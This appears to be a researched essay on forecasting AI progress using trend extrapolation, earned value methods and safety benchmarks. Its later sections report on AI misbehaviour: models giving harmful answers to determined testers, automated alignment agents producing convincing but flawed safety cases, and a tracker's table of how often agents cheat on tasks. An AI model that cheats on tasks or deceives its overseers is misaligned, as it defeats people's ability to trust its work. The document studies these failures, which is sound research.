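The 65% covers revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research, as well as benchmark progress. It also depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. On one measure, the time horizon at which AI models succeed 80% of the time, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' own model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained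 an error.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90%. The update also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the calculation, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, so part of the increase may come from removing a prediction that was far off. Either way, these forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, while almost nobody in the 2021 contest overestimated progress in language models.

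Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had submitted her forecasts a week before OpenAI announced o3.

### Did forecasters learn, or did different people answer?

Respondents to the AI Digest survey were not a typical group of experts. Most found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. People who expect fast progress will make high forecasts, and in a year of fast progress they will look accurate whether or not they have learned from earlier mistakes.

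The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys invited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

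This miss looks worse than it was, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved just one problem, but together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Even so, the experts had expected the best model to take five years to go from one solved problem to five.

A model passed or came close to the panel's next benchmark forecasts even sooner, before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May,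 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

So invited experts still tend to forecast progress that is too slow. Much of the difference between the 2021 contest and the AI Digest survey probably comes from who took part. The panel seems to be learning something, though. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-level scale. But this change is modest, and it didn't prevent the low forecast for time horizons.

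Selection doesn't fully explain this either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The periods also differed, since the survey covered 2025 and LEAP's misses came at the end of that year and in 2026, when AI seems to have been improving faster.

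Cotra's record partly separates these two explanations, because the same person made the forecasts for both years. After being too optimistic about 2025, she made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. For example, models had already solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, though none had organised a wedding. Her predictions covered practical tasks rather than benchmark scores, and she notes that she picked tasks that are easy to specify, which favours AI. But her errors changed direction between the two years, so a forecaster can't correct for them by always adding a few points.

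AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, and entries closed on 25 January. The answers to most of its questions depend on the situation on 31 December. One question also became a play-money prediction market on Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In early March, the market's odds implied a median of about 3.9 months. METR's estimate in November was 3.6 months, although METR had changed its tasks by then and the market uses its own formula. By March, traders had seen the striking result for Claude Opus 4.6, which the survey's respondents had not.

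### Scores at a date and dates for a score

Nearly all of these questions were about the score on a given date, and converting the errors from points into time changes which forecasts look bad. The Cybench forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. If progress during 2025 was steady in log-odds, models would have reached 62% around the middle of the year, so the forecast was about six months off. The SWE-bench forecast of 88% was only 7 points too high, but on the same assumption models would need another 13 months to reach it if 2025's pace is measured from o3's score, or about five months if it is measured from the earlier score of 55%.

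Few surveys have asked for a date directly. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament did, and both groups thought its outcome less likely than the scores reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. LEAP's early surveys came close to asking for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 23% of experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but models saturated its hardest tier in September 2026.

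LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. About a year later, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A 60% chance by 2040 allows for an early solution, so this result alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it is another error in the same direction.

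People have also forecast when AI will match the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two guesses. The election forecaster Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Superforecasters were closer to Cowen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP survey in which their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, was 2028.

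In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) says that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, but questions what the test, ForecastBench, measures. On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction-market price. As of 11 August, 442 of the forecasters tested had done worse than that price, and none had done significantly better. A model could therefore score well by copying the price, so it is unclear whether AI has matched the superforecasters' skill or only their score.

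Asking forecasters for both a score and a date can show whether their forecasts are consistent. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around September 2027. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel when models would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median expert said 2030, more than two years later. Experts may have expected progress to slow after 2026, or they may not have connected the two questions. The superforecasters said 2028, which is nearly consistent with their forecast of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and the public said 2037.

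## Does early progress predict the end of projects in engineering and science?

Few benchmarks have a record long enough to test the linear rule properly, but managers of large engineering projects have applied it to costs since the 1960s. In 1967 the US Department of Defense began requiring contractors to report how much of the planned work they had done and what it had cost. Those reports led to a method called earned value management, and hundreds of finished contracts now show how accurate its forecasts are.

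### The linear rule with dollars in place of years

Take a contract with a budget of $100 million, spread evenly over 40 months. After 10 months, the plan called for $25 million of work. The contractor has done work that the budget priced at $20 million, and has spent $22 million on it. Managers call the $20 million the earned value. Dividing it by the total budget gives the completion fraction, 20%. Two ratios then describe how the contract is going:

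cost performance index = earned value ÷ actual cost = 20 ÷ 22 = 0.909

schedule performance index = earned value ÷ planned value = 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80

To forecast the final cost, GAO's *Project Future Performance*, part of a guide from the US Congress's audit office, adds the money already spent to the budget for the remaining work, adjusted for efficiency so far. With the cost index, that gives

22 + 80 ÷ 0.909 = $110 million.

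The sum always equals the budget divided by the cost index, here 100 ÷ 0.909. This is the same as the money spent divided by the fraction completed, 22 ÷ 0.20, so it is the linear rule applied to cost. Applied to time, the linear rule gives 10 ÷ 0.20 = 50 months. Dividing the planned 40 months by the schedule index also gives 50, but only because this plan spreads the work evenly.

### A schedule index that always ends at 1

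The schedule index stops working late in a project. Suppose the contractor keeps doing $2 million of work a month and finishes in month 50. After month 40, the planned value stays at $100 million because the plan has no more work in it, while the earned value continues to rise. The index climbs to 0.90 in month 45 and reaches 1.00 at the end, the value for a project exactly on time, even though this one is ten months late.

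In 2003, Walt Lipke proposed a fix called earned schedule, which divides the time the plan allowed for the work done so far by the time it actually took. In month 45 the contractor has done $90 million of work, which the plan had scheduled to be done by month 36. The time-based index is 36 ÷ 45 = 0.80, and it is still 0.80 when the contract finishes.

Crumrine, Ritschel and White (2014), in *Earned Schedule 10 Years Later*, compared the two indices on 64 contracts for US Air Force aircraft, treating any value below 0.90 as a sign of trouble. The usual index flagged 12 contracts at 20% complete but only one at 90%, while the time-based index flagged 20 at both points. The time-based index was also closer to the final schedule result in 58% of the readings, compared with 37% for the usual index, which suggests that its extra flags were not all false alarms.

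### Is the cost index stable after 20%?

The cost index became famous through the A-12, a stealth bomber that the Pentagon cancelled in January 1991. Christensen and Heise report in *Cost Performance Index Stability* that the A-12's cost index was 0.76 when the project was 48% complete. To finish on budget, the contractors would have needed an index of 1.22 on the remaining work, which meant doing 60% more work per dollar than they had so far. A Navy inquiry criticised the programme's manager for treating the forecast from the cost index as the maximum final cost, when past contracts suggested that it was the minimum.

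Christensen and Heise tested whether the index stabilises early. They examined 155 defence contracts from 1971 to 1991 and called the index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values after that point differed by less than 0.20. The index was stable from 20% completion onwards in 134 of the 155 contracts (86%).

Later accounts overstated the finding. Christensen and Templin (2002) wrote in *EAC Evaluation Methods* that all 155 contracts had passed the original test, and that people usually took this to mean that the index stays within 0.10 of its value at 20% complete. That condition is stricter, because an index that falls from 1.00 to 0.85 passes the original test but fails this one. GAO repeats a version of the stricter rule as a research finding.

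Christensen and Templin then tested the stricter version on 240 contracts and found that the average change after 20% was 0.085 for contracts finished by the end of 1991 and 0.067 for those started later. But an average below 0.10 is compatible with many contracts changing by more than that. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, counted how many of 209 contracts stayed within each limit:

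| Test | From 20% complete | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost index varies by no more than 0.20 | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Cost index stays within 0.10 of its final value | 56% | 76% | 96% |
| Time-based schedule index stays within 0.10 of its final value | 58% | 70% | 87% |

So the popular version of the rule holds for little more than half of the contracts. Even when it holds, it allows a wide range of final costs. In the example, a final index within 0.10 of 0.909 means a final cost between $99 million and $124 million, from slightly under budget to a large overrun. Dates are also harder to predict than costs. The cost index stayed within 0.10 for four-fifths of the contracts once they were 55% complete, but the schedule index didn't reach that level of stability until they were 75% complete.

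Christensen and Heise point out that some of this stability arises because the index is cumulative, so each new month affects it less than the last. When they calculated the index from three months of work at a time, only 6% of the contracts were stable after the halfway point. However, this effect explains little of the stability at 20% completion, when four-fifths of the work is still to come. Efficiency on the remaining work only has to average less than 0.88 for an index of 1.00 at that point to end below 0.90. Just over half of the contracts avoided a change of this size in either direction, which is some evidence, though not strong, that early efficiency persists.

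Early forecasts also tend to be too optimistic. Among Christensen and Templin's 147 older contracts, the average index fell from 0.996 at 20% complete to 0.951 at the end. Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* cites a Pentagon review of over 500 contracts, which concluded that a contract with an overrun at 15% complete was highly unlikely to recover. The average index hardly fell in the 52 contracts that started after 1991, and Christensen and Templin speculate that the A-12 scandal had improved management. But that group leaves out long contracts, because it includes only those that were nearly finished when they collected their data. The index fell most, from 0.990 to 0.896, in the 41 contracts that were under way at the end of 1991.

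### Hindsight in the completion fraction

These studies use information that a manager doesn't have during the project. Petter and colleagues calculated the completion fraction from each contract's final budget. A manager has only the current budget, and customers often add work. In 46 of Christensen and Heise's 155 contracts, the customer added so much work that the completion fraction could go down. A contract that looked 20% complete might turn out to have been only 15% complete, just as a research agenda becomes less complete when its list of problems grows.

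Petter and colleagues also excluded contracts whose managers had abandoned the original budget and set a new one, because a new budget restarts the indices. This removed 165 of their initial 822 contracts (20%). Earlier studies of defence contracts made the same exclusion. Early figures were probably poor predictors of the final cost for many of the excluded contracts, and nobody has found a way to tell in advance which contracts will be given a new budget.

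Outside large defence contracts, the index seems to settle much later. Petter and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Henderson and Zwikael of 45 construction and information technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, in which the index often settled only after 80% completion. Novelty and length also affect how early forecasts become accurate. In *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts*, Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) studied 27 long contracts to develop new systems. On average, forecasts from the cost index came within 10% of the final cost only when the work was about 70% complete, and they were too low for most of the project's life. Vuu and colleagues compare this with 50% and 55% in two earlier studies that didn't single out long projects. Research is more like developing a new aircraft than building the hundredth copy of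 one, so the 70% figure is more relevant to it.

### Why plans are too optimistic

Earned value forecasts use performance so far, which people tend to ignore when they plan their own work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in 1979. People who commit it believe their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

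Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses, and got the real dates from the course coordinator. The students gave a best estimate, as well as dates for if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible.

| Forecast | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
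| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The theses were already close to completion, so these errors come from relatively easy forecasts. The averages also leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished even by their worst-case date.

Still, students who predicted longer times generally took longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). Multiplying every best estimate by 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing the order of the estimates. A consistent bias like this is easier to correct than errors that change direction from year to year.

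In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some people to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the optimism disappeared. When people predicted how long someone else would take, they expected the work to take longer than it did.

### Forecasting from similar projects

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each overran its original estimate, and uses the spread of those overruns to adjust the estimate for the new project. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, notes that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. Britain had already made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003.

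Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun on big British projects fell from 38% to 5% after Britain adopted the method. The share of projects that finished within budget was also 12% above the British target, while American projects, which didn't use the method, fell 17% short. But overruns are measured against estimates, so raising every estimate by 31% would have turned a 38% overrun into a 5% one without reducing any project's actual cost. That would still be better forecasting, which is the method's purpose. Park also reports the objection that generous budgets tend to get spent, in which case a higher forecast would partly cause the higher spending it predicts. Britain's transport department applies the method only to costs, so its results provide little evidence about finishing dates.

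Researchers disagree about whether optimism is the main cause of overruns. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes a long dispute with researchers who blame complexity and ordinary error, and who point out that some estimators are too pessimistic. Reference class forecasting can correct for past overruns whatever caused them. Few studies compare it directly with earned value. One study in the review found that reference classes gave better forecasts, but it used data from a single construction project. In another study, of 420 Turkish buildings, reference classes improved on conventional cost estimates. A separate study by the same researchers found that reference classes were most accurate early in a project, but that statistical models did better after the design stage.

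The forecaster also has to choose a reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues list average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. For a project planned to take 40 months, these averages imply totals of 49, 58 and 70 months. A hydroelectric dam belongs to two of those classes, and an alignment programme doesn't clearly belong to any well-documented class.

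### The Human Genome Project at 1%

The usual counterexample to the linear rule is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, says that after seven years the project had read 1% of the genome, and critics concluded it would take 700 years. Kurzweil replied that the project was about halfway done, because the amount read was doubling every year and 1% is less than seven doublings from 100%.

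The project began in October 1990, so these are the forecasts for someone standing in October 1997:

| Method | Finish |
|---|---|
| Linear rule, 7 ÷ 0.01 | 2690 |
| Doubling every year from 1% | mid-2004 |
| The project's original 15-year plan | 2005 |
| Actual announcement of completion | April 2003 |

Seven years out of twelve and a half is 56%, so Kurzweil was right that the project was about halfway. But the finished share of the genome did not double steadily. The project's leaders reported 180 million finished letters in October 1998, or 6% of the genome. If the 1% figure for a year earlier was correct, the total had grown sixfold in twelve months, so the real share in 1997 may well have been higher. By June 2000, when the project announced a rough draft, 24% was in finished form, which is two doublings in 20 months. The finished sequence of April 2003 covered about 92%, so the last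 two doublings took nearly three years. Growth was much faster than Kurzweil's rate at first and slower later, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

An S-curve predicts the timing fairly well here. Extending the 1998 and 2000 figures as a straight line in log-odds gives a date of March 2004 for reaching 92%, which is eleven months late. Assuming steady doubling instead gives early 2002, which is fourteen months early.

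The simpler explanation for the low score in 1997 is that the project had spent its early years mapping the chromosomes and making sequencing cheaper, and only began pilot projects for large-scale human sequencing in 1996. The share of letters read was a poor measure of the work done, and anyone who knew the plan would have expected it to be tiny. The project finished only about two years ahead of that plan. By the late 1990s, sequencing was a repetitive process with a known number of letters to get through, and from 1998 a private rival, Celera, gave the public project a reason to hurry. People also remember this case because it ended well, and would be less likely to retell one that reached 1% after seven years and then stalled.

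Even here, the completion date depends on what counts as finished. In 2003, about 8% of the human genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. Another consortium published the first complete sequence in 2022.

### Problems with no visible completion fraction

A famous conjecture in mathematics has no measure of progress equivalent to the number of letters read. It stays open until someone proves or disproves it, and partial results rarely show how far away that is. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of them do, Brian Conrey raised this to two-fifths in 1989, and by 2020 other mathematicians had raised it to just over five-twelfths, or about 42%. Treating that figure as a completion fraction and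 extrapolating the pace from 1989 to 2020 would put 100% more than a thousand years away. Even 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because the figure is a limiting proportion and leaves room for exceptions.

Without a completion fraction, a forecaster can still ask how long such problems usually last. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette did this in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), using both solved and open conjectures. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being settled each year. The chance of a solution within t years is then

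1 − e^(−0.01t),

which comes to 10% after ten years and 50% after 69. The average wait is 100 years. Under this model, the age of a problem is irrelevant. A conjecture that has been open for 150 years has the same expected wait as one from last week.

AI Impacts did a similar analysis of conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found a half-life of a little over a century, which means that about 0.6% of the open conjectures are settled each year. Neither result is firm. Hisano and Sornette thought that their data were too sparse and that the growing number of mathematicians hid the true pattern, so their failure to reject a constant rate does little to confirm one. Lists of conjectures also tend to leave out those settled within a few months, because these seldom become famous enough to include.

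### The break of 2026

The seven Millennium Prize Problems provide a small test of that rate. The test is fair because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in 2000, before any of the problems had been solved. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had settled one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. The seven problems had been open for a total of about 155 years since the list was fixed, so one proof gives a rate of 0.6% a year per problem, in line with the older estimates.

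Then AI helped to settle at least two of the other six within three months. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, came in September 2026, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 of the company's agents found it in 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If each problem had a 1% chance per year of being settled, the chance of settling two or more of the six in a given year would be 0.15%, or about 1 in 700, so this is strong evidence of a structural break.

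The new rate is much harder to estimate. Solving two out of six problems in a year is compatible with a yearly chance from 4% to 78%, and even the bottom of that range is several times the old rate. These problems also attract the most effort, so obscure conjectures may be getting solved more slowly. The 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark should eventually give a better estimate, because Bloom picked them before anyone knew which would be solved.

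Partial progress gave little warning that one of Paul Erdős's conjectures was about to be resolved. In 1946 he conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In 1984 mathematicians proved that it can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and for four decades nobody lowered that exponent. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

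### A list with a known length

Counting solved problems works better when the list of problems is fixed. In 1999 Paul and Jack Abad listed a hundred notable theorems, and the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk has since tracked how many have been formalised, meaning written out as proofs that a computer can check. All the theorems already had ordinary proofs, so the goal was clearly achievable, and anyone could look up what fraction had been formalised.

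The count stood at around 80 in 2008. Starting the clock in 1999, the linear rule gives

9 ÷ 0.80 = 11 years in total,

with a finish in 2010. By 2025 the count was 99. The pace had dropped sharply, partly because people had formalised some of the theorems before the list existed, which made the early rate look too high, and partly because they had naturally left the hardest for last. The one remaining was Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof, by Andrew Wiles with help from Richard Taylor, runs to well over a hundred pages and relies on decades of earlier theory that also has to be formalised. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a five-year project in 2024 to do a large part of that work. The list was 99% complete, but the last theorem probably needed more work than dozens of the others put together.

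## Do early scores on safety measures predict when the target will be met?

Some parts of safety research are also scored on fixed tests, so forecasters can treat them like any other benchmark. The longest record is for robustness, a model's ability to give the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too slight for most people to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Much of the work since has used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks.

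The robust score is the share of 10,000 test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after testers have altered each one to try to make it fail. In the most widely used version, brightness values run from 0 to 255 and none may change by more than 8. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, introduced a public leaderboard that puts every model through the same automated tests. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, had already run those tests on older models, which extends the record back to 2018:

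| Date | Best robust score |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| April 2024 | 73.7% |
| June 2024 | 75.3% |
| July 2026 | 75.3% |

The scores for 2023 and April 2024 come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record to 75.3%, which was still the highest score on the standard tests when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard.

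The best score rose by 22.5 points in the three years to March 2021, by 8.7 points in the next three and a quarter years, and not at all in the two years after that. The newest of the 98 models dates from 2024, so the best score may have stopped rising partly because researchers had moved on to other problems.

Progress on ordinary accuracy didn't carry over to robustness. By 2019 the best standard model classified 99.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. The most robust model scores only 93.6% on unaltered pictures, so its robustness comes with a loss of about six points in ordinary accuracy.

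### A finishing date that keeps receding

In 2018, five years after the problem became known, the linear rule would have given

5 ÷ 0.44 = 11.4 years in total,

with a perfect score in 2024. The same straight line passes 75% in the middle of 2021, and models took three years longer than that.

Forecasts from two scores did no better. Here are the dates for reaching 90%, as a forecaster would have calculated them at four different times:

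| Forecast made in | Scores used | 90% by straight line | 90% by log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2018 and 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
| March 2021 | 2018 and March 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
| June 2024 | March 2021 and June 2024 | 2029 | 2032 |
| July 2026 | March 2021 and July 2026 | 2035 | 2040 |

Over seven years, the log-odds forecast of when the target would be met moved 18 years later. The expected wait grew from three years to nearly fourteen, even though the score rose by 16 points. By contrast, trend forecasts of AI capability have mostly predicted too little progress. Forecasters in the 2021 contest also expected too little progress from language models, but they expected too much on adversarial CIFAR-10.

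### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a simple problem was still unsolved. They trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated pictures, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training. With perfect training pictures it becomes

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here L is a blend of the model's errors on altered and unaltered pictures, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. The researchers calculated that E corresponds to a score of about 90%.

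The researchers then checked whether people could do better. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would get all the others right, their average score on the full set would be 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object or seemed to show a different one. Leaving these out raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human score from 90.5% to 96.5%.

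CIFAR-10 robustness seems to have a noise ceiling of about 90%, but the evidence from human classification is weak. It comes from only three colleagues, and nobody tested the assumption that they would have classified the other 7,371 pictures perfectly.

Knowing the ceiling in 2021 would have removed only about a third of the forecast error. A logistic curve through the scores from 2018 and March 2021 reaches 91% by July 2026 if its ceiling is 100%, and 86% if its ceiling is 90%, but the best score was 75%. The rest of the error comes from progress slowing much earlier than a logistic curve does.

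The scaling law suggests where the slowdown came from. Training the record model took a little over 10^21 arithmetic operations, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take roughly 10^30, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That is up to a billion times as much computing. If researchers quadrupled the computing they spent on this problem every year, they would need

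ln(10^9) ÷ ln 4 = 15 years,

which would take them to 2039. This is a rough figure, because the target lies almost on the ceiling, where a small error in the fitted curve changes the computing required by a large factor. Better methods could also bring the date forward. By following their own formula, the researchers beat the previous record by about a point with a model less than a third of the size and the same amount of computing for training.

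### Scores that fall when the tests improve

A later evaluation can't normally undo a model's success on a mathematics problem, but it can lower a robustness score. A model should get credit for an image only if no permitted change to the image would fool the model. Testers can try only some of those changes, so the score they measure is an upper bound on the true score, and more thorough testing can only lower the measured score.

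Croce and Hein ran the same tests on 49 models whose developers had published robustness scores. 48 of the 49 scored lower than their developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 model dropped from 66.9% to 26.9%, and another from 31.4% to zero.

Better testing alone would also have made the forecast date almost three years later. By early 2020, the best published score had risen from 47.0% in 2018 to 68.7%, and extending that trend in log-odds gives 90% in 2023. The re-evaluated scores rose from 44.0% to 59.5% over the same period, which gives a date close to 2026.

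RobustBench makes such large revisions less likely. It runs the same tests on every model and excludes types of models that standard tests tend to overrate. It also accepts results from outside testers and lists the lowest score anyone has found. Additional testing lowered the score of the model that led in March 2021 only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

Sources disagree on the current record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the 73.7% model from Bartoldson and colleagues first on the leaderboard, while Bunzel ranks the newer 75.3% model first. They may be using different columns of the leaderboard. Bunzel ranks by the standard tests, and the newer model would lose first place if a stronger outside test had lowered its score below 73.7%. In that case, the record has hardly moved since April 2024.

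Researchers who study language models don't have a record like this. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that safety problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved on from image classifiers. A picture of a cat has one right label, but people disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful. Testers often use another language model to decide, and it makes mistakes too. There is also no natural limit on what a user may type, like the limit on brightness changes for images. Companies update their models without announcing it, so two scores a year apart may not be for the same system.

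Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are probably harder to misuse on average. But they see little improvement in the worst case, since determined testers can still get harmful answers from most models. A forecast therefore has to state whether it concerns the average or the worst case. A company could cut the average failure rate from 10% to 1% within a year and still not know when it will have a model that nobody can get to misbehave.

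### What would full coverage of a model mean?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its answers. They have no single benchmark, but some report how much they can explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which one of Anthropic's models answered particular prompts, and got a satisfying account for about a quarter of those they tried.

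A forecaster could treat that quarter as the fraction of the work completed. Counting from 2020, when researchers set out a programme for explaining image networks circuit by circuit, the linear rule gives a total of 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 years and a finish in 2040. Counting from 2015, to include earlier work on visualising what networks respond to, it gives a finish in 2055.

It is hard to say what would have been achieved by either date. The researchers chose the prompts, most of which were short, and judged for themselves which accounts were satisfying. They acknowledged that even their successful accounts captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A score of 100% would mean that they had an account they found convincing for every prompt they tried. They could reach that score and still miss the mechanism that makes a model deceive its users. A new model might also work differently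 enough to lower the score.

More precise measures give different estimates of how much work is left. Circuit tracing describes a model's computation as a network of features that people can interpret, plus error terms for what the features miss. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes only through features. The completeness score is calculated one step at a time, so a path that passes through an error term can still count in part. In a small test on two circuits that recall capital cities, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports averages of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. If reaching those scores had taken five years, the linear rule would predict another 4.4 years on the first measure and one year on the second.

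Both measures also rate explanations of a model, and a perfectly explained model could still be unsafe. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus away from complete explanations.

### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

Progress on failures that are easy to measure may now be much faster than the robustness record suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data meant to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

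The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

The comparison was not quite even, because each human method was a single attempt, while the agents could try to improve the scores directly. Still, if agents can work on any failure that has a score, the pace of the past ten years, when people did this work by hand, may be a poor guide to the pace of the next two. That would be a structural break like the one in mathematics in 2026.

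But robustness had a clear score for years and progress slowed anyway. The likely difference is that the agents were reducing a model's average failure rate on a set of test questions, while the CIFAR-10 tests measure the worst case for every picture. The agents also worked on small models, and a model 4.7 times as large is still far smaller than the leading ones.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest and capable agents could produce a convincing case that a model is safe while making systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Much alignment research consists of tasks without a clear right answer, and people find the results hard to check. A forecaster would then see the completion fraction rise to 100% on schedule despite the errors, much as published robustness scores once looked better than they were.

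### The best model and all the others

A capability benchmark is complete when one model reaches the target. This criterion suits safety measures poorly, because one model being honest does not prevent another from cheating.

The security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own safety tests in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), including how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Gray Swan ran the agents through 25 scenarios and reported these cheating rates, among others:

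| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Newer models don't always cheat less. Gemini 4 Neon came out after the two models above it in the table, but cheated about twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 and ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A trend line through release dates would miss most of the variation, which seems to depend more on how each company trains its models.

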